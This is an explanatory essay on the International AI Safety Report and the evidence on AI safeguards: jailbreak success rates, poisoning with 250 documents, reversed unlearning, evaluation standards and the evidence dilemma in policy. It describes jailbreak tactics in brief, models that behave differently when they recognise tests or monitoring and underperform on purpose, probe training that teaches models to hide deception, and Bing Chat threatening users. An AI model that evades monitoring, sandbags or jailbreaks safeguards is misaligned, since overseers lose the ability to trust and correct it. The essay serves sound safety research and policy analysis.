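# The International AI Safety Report on the evidence for technical safeguards

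## What the International AI Safety Report is and who wrote it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey of research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause, and how people might prevent or limit that harm. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. About a hundred researchers, advisers and government nominees contributed to each of the two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. The report's finding on safeguards has stayed much the same since the first full edition: they help, but people can get around them, and nobody can yet say reliably how well they work.

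The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. This includes a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and explains tax rules, but not a program that only plays chess. It also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, because biologists can adapt it to many different jobs. The report distinguishes a model, which is the trained network itself, from a system, which combines a model with an interface and other components. For example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. Some safeguards are in the model and others are in the rest of the system.

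### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The project began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, sets out the terms. The countries present agreed to support an independent international report on the most capable AI models. It would summarise existing research and identify where more was needed, without making policy or regulatory recommendations. Britain commissioned Bengio and offered to run the secretariat. The statement lists twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union.

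*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) presented the first results in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. It had 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris. Its 96 contributors added a discussion of models that anyone can download and marked the gaps in the evidence more clearly.

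In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) introduced the Key Update, a shorter report published between the full yearly editions. They considered a yearly report too slow because AI can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks. The first Key Update, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they mean for several risks. The second, published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

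The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and omits the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. As of December 2026, no newer edition or further Key Update had appeared.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a separate body with a much wider brief, though its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, is easy to mistake for a third edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel grouped its findings under seven headings, which include agriculture, human rights and child safety as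 well as security.

### Who writes it and who comments

The January 2025 edition had 96 contributors. Bengio, a scientific lead, a lead writer and 28 other writers produced the text. Another 32 people were senior advisers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The remaining 33 sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, which had one seat each for 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Only these panel members, about a third of the contributors, were nominated by a government or an international body. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, mistakenly describes all 96 as nominees.

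Governments nominate panel members, but Bengio, the chair, appoints the writers and senior advisers. The rules for the interim and first full editions are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and they give the chair the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording. The panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, Bengio decides, and any member who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a section headed "Differing views". The contents page of the January 2025 edition lists no such section, though its contributors write that they still disagree on several questions, "minor and major".

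Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In both cases, a large group of scientists writes one synthesis for many governments. However, governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, while no government has to approve anything in Bengio's report.

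The secretariat handles administration, including collecting the panel's comments and coordinating the resulting edits. It is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, and has some staff at Mila. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this as an arrangement that will last until the participating countries agree on a long-term home.

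For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The civil-society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Mozilla Foundation. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all among the companies whose safeguards the writers were assessing.

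Both full editions state that their writers had full discretion over the content. The UK government goes further and claims that neither industry nor government had any influence over it. Taken literally, that seems too strong. Company staff and government nominees read the drafts, and the writers took up comments they thought were right, so these readers likely had some influence, as reviewers ordinarily do. Under the rules, though, no company or government had a veto.

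Countries that nominate panel members do not thereby endorse the report. Panel members give only technical feedback, and neither they nor the writers endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, of Bengio, or of the governments that supported the work. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) uses the phrase "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate only in that they supported the project and nominated panel members. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Anyone who quotes a passage on weak safeguards as a joint position of thirty governments, or as a call for a particular law, is making a claim that the writers took care to avoid. Their stated aim is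 to help policymakers with what they call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

### What the writers accept as evidence

Each full edition has a cut-off date for evidence. The first edition's was 5 December 2024. Around the end of that year, before the edition was published, OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio put a note at the front of the edition asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 its newest evidence is a year old.

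Much AI research circulates as preprints, which are papers posted before a journal or conference has reviewed them. A survey limited to reviewed work would miss much recent research, so the rules allow unreviewed sources if they are of high quality. According to Bengio, the contributors judged quality by whether a source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier literature and possible objections, describes its methods and their limitations, and has been influential among scientists. Applying these criteria takes judgement, and the last one probably favours groups that are already well known.

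Another difficulty is that the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it. The writers disclose such ties in the reference list, where an asterisk marks any report that a for-profit AI company published and any preprint on which at least half of the authors list such companies as their affiliations. They leave readers to decide how much to discount these sources. In the second Key Update, for example, the chart of how often attackers get past leading models draws on two sources, and both have asterisks.

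A reference without an asterisk can still have company authors. A preprint with four company authors out of ten gets no asterisk. Company papers that have gone through peer review also seem to get none. In the interim report, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, published in the proceedings of a major conference, has no asterisk, while the company's technical reports do.

### Technical safeguards and the terms for judging them

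A technical safeguard is a measure that developers build into a model, or the system around it, to prevent misuse or malfunction. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by the stage at which they are applied.

- **In training.** The developer shapes the model itself, for instance by training a chatbot to decline when a user asks for help with making a weapon.
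- **In deployment.** The developer adds protection around the finished model. A typical case is a filter, a separate program that checks each answer and blocks the ones it classes as dangerous before the user sees them.
- **After deployment.** People watch how others use the system and trace what comes out of it. A watermark, a hidden pattern in an AI-generated image, can help an investigator establish later that a machine made the picture. It does nothing to stop anyone making it.

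Three easily confused terms describe how well a system behaves. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines is *safe* to the extent that it avoids harmful outputs, such as a wrong dose. It is *robust* if it stays safe across a wide range of circumstances, such as when a question is full of spelling mistakes or is in a language that was rare in the training data. It is *adversarially robust* if it stays safe even when somebody tries to make it fail, for example by wording a dangerous request so that it looks harmless.

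The last of these is a much harder standard to meet. If a chatbot goes wrong on one question in a hundred thousand, ordinary users will rarely encounter the problem. But attackers search for that question, and once they find it, they can reuse and share it. A good record with ordinary users is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand a determined attacker.

Red-teaming is the usual way of getting better evidence. People or programs search a system for weaknesses and adapt to what they find. Before a launch, a company might ask testers to spend two weeks trying to get forbidden answers out of its chatbot. When it refuses, they try another approach, and they record whatever works. A benchmark, by contrast, uses the same tasks however the system responds. Developers can also turn the weaknesses a red team finds into training examples so that the model learns to resist them, which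 is called adversarial training. A red team that finds nothing has shown only that those testers did not find a weakness with the skills and time they had.

Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers layer several so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but something that slips through one slice will often hit a solid part of the next. The benefit depends on the layers failing for unrelated reasons. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot is trained to refuse nine out of ten harmful requests, and a filter blocks nine out of ten harmful answers. If their failures are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred succeeds. If the requests that get past the training also tend to produce answers that get past the filter, the rate moves back towards one in ten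 and the filter adds very little.

Layering safeguards is hardest for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers gain a great deal from this because they can study the model directly and adapt it cheaply. But somebody who runs Llama on their own computer doesn't have to install a filter, and no company is watching what they do with it. Of the three kinds of safeguard, only those from training reliably come with the download. A user with the right skills can often undo them by training the model a little further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

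## How well safeguards work, and why there is no standard measure

The International AI Safety Report concluded in its first full edition, in January 2025, that no existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, such as instructions for committing a crime. It also found no technique that could give even an approximate guarantee against a particular harm. Attackers could get past a model's safety training with low to moderate effort, usually with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Users got around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release.

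The International AI Safety Report assessed filters and monitoring more favorably. They are simple to add and often work well in ordinary use, but researchers lacked comprehensive measurements of how effective they are in the real world and how easily malicious users can get around them. It was also unclear how often people used jailbreaks to cause real harm outside research.

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported in the second Key Update that skilled attackers using prompt injection succeed about half the time when they get ten tries. They describe prompt injection as giving a model specific inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The estimate comes from AI developers' own reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate fell slightly over that period. They also cite a crowd-sourced exercise, run by the AI Security Institute and the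 security firm Gray Swan, that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks (62,000 by the Institute's count). That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed.

The same update reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can teach it to produce unwanted output in response to specific prompts. Larger models don't seem to need more, and one person could write that many. Bengio and colleagues see this as a sign that breaking safeguards is getting easier relative to maintaining them, though such an experiment can't show whether anyone has done it to a commercial model.

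The International AI Safety Report calls the protections for open-weight models immature. Developers have tried "unlearning", or training a model to lose dangerous knowledge, but other researchers reversed it with fewer than 100 training examples. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data works better. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. But Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who works on the method, estimates that it suits knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and not much else. Her remarks are in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting by the safety research organisation FAR.AI.

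In November, the International AI Safety Report also gave a new explanation for the uncertainty about safeguards: the field has few "shared metrics" or evaluation methods for tracking how safeguards perform over time.

The second full edition, in February 2026, was somewhat more positive about layering safeguards. Developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs, and attacks have become harder. But Bengio and colleagues write that attackers "still succeed at a high rate". Their evidence is a redrawn version of the November chart, now covering models from May 2024 to August 2025, so it is not independent confirmation. Users could still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

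### Newer results

External tests suggest that the best safeguards have improved more than the November figure implies. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute's red team also looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work against a model's safety rules in general. According to Computer Weekly, the time the team needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours. The team still found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

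*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) scores four leading models, tested under identical conditions, by how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Open-weight models are even easier to misuse. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI said at the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* that fifteen minutes of searching is enough to find and download a jailbroken version of Google's Gemma 4.

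The figure of "about half the time" is therefore probably too pessimistic for the strongest closed models of mid-2026 and too optimistic for many open-weight ones. The comparison is rough because prompt injection and jailbreaking for weapons advice are different attacks.

Even the good results may be fragile. Adam Gleave, also of FAR.AI, said at the workshop that its red team now rarely gets past every layer of safeguards on a leading closed model. Instead, the team finds that all the layers fail except one, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system. Such a system has the same attack success rate as one whose layers all work.

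### What "half the time" leaves open

The ten-attempt figure is the closest the International AI Safety Report comes to a headline number, but very different safeguards could produce the same figure.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever its target (the forbidden action an attacker is trying to bring about), and independently of the other attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. If that chance is 50%, *p* is about 6.7%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.9%.

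If the first attempt always succeeds against half the targets and no attempt ever succeeds against the other half, the success rate is 50% after one attempt and stays there however many more the attacker makes.

| Attempts | All targets equally weak | Half always fail, half never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

The two systems need different fixes. Blocking an account after three attempts lowers the success rate to about 19% in the first system but achieves nothing in the second, where the developer should find out what is wrong with the weak half. Real systems probably lie between the two, and attempts on them are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures. A reader would need success rates at several numbers of attempts, broken down by target, to tell the two systems apart.

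### Four layers of assessment and three requirements

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report divides the assessment of AI into four layers. The first is model testing, mostly by running benchmarks, and the second is red-teaming. The third, field testing, studies people using a system in realistic conditions, for example by comparing how well volunteers do a task with and without AI. The fourth, long-term impact assessment, tracks the effects on people and society over time.

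They also set three requirements for a measurement. It should be valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure; reliable, meaning it gives consistent results when repeated; and practical, meaning evaluators can carry it out with the time, money and access they have. Nobody has yet shown that any of the four layers meets all three requirements for safeguards.

Safeguard tests can be invalid for basic reasons. Academic researchers have commonly counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply starts with something like "Sure, I can help with that". In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave explains that this no longer works because OpenAI now trains models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part. A user who asks how to build explosives gets a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture, which the old scoring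 method would record as a failed safeguard.

The opposite mistake is to credit safeguards when a model simply lacks the information to do harm. A model with no information about pathogens will give no dangerous advice about them, with or without safeguards. FAR.AI therefore argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards. A chatbot that refuses every request would also block every attack, so Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a benchmark for national security risks, checks whether safeguards allow useful answers as well as whether they stop harmful ones.

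It's also unclear how much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker. Gleave cites researchers at ETH Zurich who found that jailbreaking could cut accuracy by up to 92% in a model trained to refuse mathematics questions. Researchers at Anthropic later found that this loss nearly disappears in newer models. Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on the loss for safety.

A model can also pass current tests and still be unsafe, because its performance before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, researchers retrained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Field tests should catch more of this, but ordinary use is hard to simulate. Long-term assessments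 come closest to measuring actual harm, but they also make it hardest to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

Red-teaming is particularly weak on reliability because the result depends on who is on the team, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds they run. Two competent teams can easily report different rates for the same model. A fixed set of prompts is easier to repeat, but small changes in wording can shift the score considerably, and developers can often raise the score without reducing the underlying risk.

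Companies have sometimes given outside evaluators only several days with a new model before its release. Many evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, though measuring what a safeguard blocks requires a version of the model without it. Computing costs also matter. Noam Brown of OpenAI pointed out at the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* that the newest models keep improving past tens of millions of tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning. A test with a small computing budget may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

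Rare failures are hard to measure because they require very large tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary requests goes wrong, a tester needs about 300,000 randomly chosen requests in a row without a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing before release assumes that a model will behave afterwards as it did in the test. In the first Key Update, in October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and produced misleading output, for instance by performing worse than they could. They were unsure what the evidence, most of it from laboratories, meant for real use. By February 2026 they were more worried, and wrote that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

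Lu Wang of the University of Michigan presented newer results at the Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026. Her method gives a model a developer's instruction that conflicts with its own values, then compares how often the model complies with and without apparent monitoring. The gap in compliance was wide across models and grew as the stated chance of monitoring rose, which suggests that making a test look slightly more realistic will not solve the problem.

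Looking inside the model helps only to a limited extent. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI studied training that penalizes a model when a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity, detects deception. Stronger penalties mostly taught models to hide the deception, though some settings produced honest work where training without the probe had produced cheating.

A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested is most troubling for safeguards that depend on the model's own training. A separate filter should block the same text whether or not the model has recognised a test.

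### Dobbe's objection: safety belongs to whole systems

A week after the first full edition appeared, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticized its approach from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazardous software for decades. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that safety is a property of a whole system in use, including its operators, their training and the rules they follow. A model by itself can be reliable, but nobody can say whether it is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

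Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Someone can use a perfectly reliable facial recognition system to persecute a minority. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe also objects that the edition's definition of a system leaves out the user.

The writers had already accepted part of this. Their first edition names system safety as a useful approach, and Dobbe credits them for it but notes that the executive summary omits it. The first edition also states that risks depend heavily on how and where people use AI, and two of its four layers of assessment cover more than the model itself. In the 2026 edition, which lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers, Bengio and colleagues write that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety on their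 own. They also discuss society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm.

Still, the available numbers mostly measure models and their filters. An attack success rate does not measure whether anyone was harmed, and neither would a better version of it, so Dobbe seems right on this point.

The objection is weaker for deliberate misuse. Unlike an airline pilot, who wants to land safely and works under supervision, someone who deliberately misuses a public chatbot to get help with a pathogen has no such supervisor. Later barriers, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, may not catch them. The model's refusal and the filter around it are two of the few obstacles, so their failure rates are worth knowing even if they don't amount to a measure of safety.

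### Attempts at a shared measure

Several organisations have proposed ways to make results comparable. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers general principles for testing safeguards against misuse. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, introduces version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The benchmark's main metric, the Resilience Gap, is the difference between how safely a model responds normally and how safely it responds under attack.

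The gap between a model's safe-response rates on ordinary prompts and on attacks can mislead readers who see it alone. If one model responds safely to 99% of ordinary prompts and 80% of attacks, and another to 60% and 55%, the second has the smaller gap (5 points against 19) but is less safe on both kinds of prompt.

FAR.AI's measure, the cost of a reliable jailbreak, is easier to relate to real attackers and accounts for their persistence. But it depends on the testers' skill and on which attacks they know, and the first ranking covers only four models. FAR.AI published the measure alongside a proposed minimum standard consisting entirely of defences some developers already use.

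Rival rankings do not always agree. Pelrine singled out GPT-5.5 as a model that resists jailbreaks well even without external filters. But when the same model entered the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, which sells security products, it placed well down the table with a score of 65, while the best models scored above 90. Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also lost between 11 and 18 points from one update of that table to the next. Unless Alibaba had altered the models, the test must have changed.

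None of these measures has become standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. It makes seven recommendations for a standard. Gleave would like a standard that could give more than 99% confidence that any system following it is safe. In July 2026, he told the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* that the field did not yet have standard benchmarks for reliability.

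## The evidence dilemma and the objections to it

Nobody can say reliably how well safeguards work, so a government deciding whether to require them has to rely partly on guesswork. The evidence dilemma, which Bengio set out in January 2025, is a broader form of this problem. Several people who worked on the International AI Safety Report have published relevant arguments, and they disagree about how hard the dilemma is to escape.

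### The argument

The argument starts from the observation that AI sometimes improves rapidly and unexpectedly, so a risk can become serious before anyone has prepared for it. The January 2025 edition gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting, and the more valuable preparation becomes.

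Evidence builds up more slowly. While it is incomplete, officials cannot be sure whether a risk will emerge or already has. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and in some cases it may then be too late to reduce the risk.

Cheating illustrates the claim about speed better than the claim about evidence. Teachers could see the problem soon after it began, but the response was slow. The dilemma is harder for a risk that gives few early signs, such as someone using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon.

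A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, see more risk in acting early. They warn that early measures might be "ineffective or even harmful" and might become entrenched. Rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which they discuss elsewhere in the report, seem to be a good example. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and a limit on training does not count that computation. Rules that seemed sensible a few years ago may therefore miss some of the models they were written for.

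Bengio and colleagues pose the dilemma mainly about risks, though the 2026 edition adds that evidence about ways of reducing them is also slow to emerge. It is an inference from there, if a short one, that not knowing how well safeguards work makes the dilemma worse. Suppose that a harm would cost *L* and has a probability *p* of happening, and that a safeguard costing *C* would prevent a share *e* of it. On average, requiring the safeguard is worthwhile if

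*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion and the safeguard costs $1 billion. If the harm has a 10% chance of happening, the safeguard breaks even by preventing a tenth of it, but if the chance is 1%, the safeguard has to prevent all of it. Even a regulator who knew *p* exactly would still need to know *e*, and nobody knows *e* for the most serious harms.

### What companies know and others don't

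Some of the missing evidence exists inside AI companies. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in development and how their models did in internal tests. They often share little of this, especially before a release, citing both commercial and safety reasons. Bengio and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate, for instance to protect a model's security, but note that it can also conceal the use of unlicensed data.

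Outsiders can't easily produce the evidence themselves. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than any they offer the public, so independent researchers may not be studying the most relevant models.

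Evidence therefore lags for two reasons. Some questions are scientifically hard, and no law will settle them quickly. Companies already have the answers to others but haven't disclosed them, and a government could shorten that delay by requiring disclosure.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) starts from this point. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, was one of the writers of both full editions of the Safety Report. The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone the ban but not the label, because the label is how people get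 the information.

Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of this kind. Governments could, for example, require developers to register their most advanced models, commission independent risk assessments, report on how people use a model after its release and disclose serious incidents. They expect that a registration rule with a badly chosen threshold would, at worst, cause some companies to do unnecessary paperwork.

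They also argue that waiting doesn't reliably produce evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opponent in court may later read the document. So a company with no duty to keep records has a reason not to create the evidence that a cautious government is waiting for. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

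The obvious objections are that fifteen reporting duties would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. If reporting does lead to stricter rules, they say, it will be because the information persuaded people. The first reply is weaker for small developers that have made no such promises, though a threshold could exempt them.

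The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani, another writer of both editions, and sixteen co-authors called for a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. They consider its proposals too vague and worry that industry could use such language to stall, as tobacco companies once did. But they too accept that limited evidence can justify delaying substantive rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, also favoured more transparency and reporting by leading developers.

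Process rules therefore offer a way to act early at fairly low risk. They don't settle whether a government should block a release or require a particular safeguard, and if a risk emerges suddenly, the reports may arrive too late to help. The reports are also only as informative as the tests behind them, so a developer can comply with a duty to report an attack success rate and still leave readers unsure what the number means.

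### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that AI's effects will arrive suddenly. Narayanan was a senior adviser for both editions and Kapoor was one of the writers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the spread of those products through society as separate stages. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later stages are slow because people and organisations have to change how they work and, in areas such as medicine, satisfy safety rules.

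Their main historical example is electricity. Its effect barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also cite a US study that found 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will usually have time to watch a risk such as mass unemployment develop and respond to it. That would remove much of the dilemma for risks that depend on businesses reorganising themselves. But cheating spread within a year because students need nobody's permission to open a chatbot, and neither do criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that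 an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They also recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while. Slow diffusion is therefore little reassurance about deliberate misuse, which many technical safeguards are meant to address.

For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a different argument. They reject calculations like the one above because estimates of *p* are not based on a record of similar events or a precise model, and forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Many of the resilience measures they propose are "no regret" policies, which should help whether or not the worst fears about AI come true. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, protects equally against attackers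 who learned the method from a chatbot and those who learned it from a textbook.

A government can start on such measures without resolving the dilemma, which is probably the best answer to anyone who thinks it must choose between restricting AI and doing nothing. However, a government could come to regret adopting some of their recommendations. They favour open-weight releases because these spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, but they acknowledge that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

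Resilience is also slow to build. It takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government is not known for being good at this. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended against cyberattack, and until that changes, someone still has to decide whether to release a model that could help attack them.

### The cost of acting early

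In the January 2025 statement of the dilemma, an early measure can go wrong by being ineffective or unnecessary. This makes a mistaken measure sound like a minor harm. Kapoor and Narayanan think some early measures would do far more harm. They mean precautionary limits on which models companies may release, particularly when a government imposes them through emergency powers or an executive order.

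Kapoor and Narayanan compare limits on access to AI capabilities with nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent constraint, because the basic techniques are widely known and, they estimate, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to keep a capability from dangerous people would have to restrict open-weight models, then public access to commercial ones, and might eventually have to decide which research people may publish. These restrictions would do increasing harm, yet might delay the spread of the capability by only a few months.

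Encryption is their most telling precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it contain back doors for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the loss would have been enormous, but few people would have noticed it because those industries would never have existed.

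Restrictions can make the shortage of evidence worse. If only a few companies were allowed to build the most capable models, only their employees could study them closely. Many products would also depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

This argument exposes a weakness in the original statement of the dilemma, which the word "harmful" in the 2026 edition only partly repairs. But it doesn't show that waiting is safe. A few months can matter a good deal if defenders use them to fix vulnerable software, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders that time. Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. Officials could repeal the bad encryption rules, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. The argument is weak against the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues propose, which would let governments learn more before deciding whether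 to restrict anything.

### Two ways out, both of which need measurements

The January 2025 edition mentions two kinds of arrangement that may reduce the dilemma. In the first, a company or government agrees in advance on measures to take if new evidence of a risk emerges. In the second, a developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.

A trigger and a requirement to prove safety differ most when tests are inconclusive. Under a trigger, the release goes ahead unless someone finds evidence of danger, while a requirement to prove safety delays it until someone finds evidence of safety. Each arrangement therefore settles the dilemma by deciding beforehand who bears the consequences of not knowing. Inconclusive tests are common because the field lacks shared metrics, and good measurements would make them rarer.

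Companies have mostly chosen triggers, which they set out in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. These are published policies on how a company will test its most capable models and what protections it will add as they improve. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, more than double the number at the start of the year. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

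A trigger works best if everyone knows beforehand what will set it off. Bengio and colleagues found that the thresholds in these frameworks are often implicit. Many companies don't link a model's capabilities to real-world harm, and outsiders have to infer how much risk a company accepts from how it responds, such as by delaying a release. Suppose a company promises extra protection once a model gives novices "meaningful help" with a weapon. Two competent testers could disagree about whether the same results meet that threshold., They would have less room to disagree if the company had specified a test and a score.

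Most of these commitments are also voluntary. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft.

The usual way to prove a system safe in advance is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long used them in aviation and nuclear power. Several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but few use them so far, and experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found no well-established methodology for applying them to the most advanced models, partly because it is hard to see how these models work. It concluded that using safety cases may be inadvisable if such problems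 remain unsolved. An elaborate argument built on weak tests might persuade people who would rightly have doubted the tests alone.

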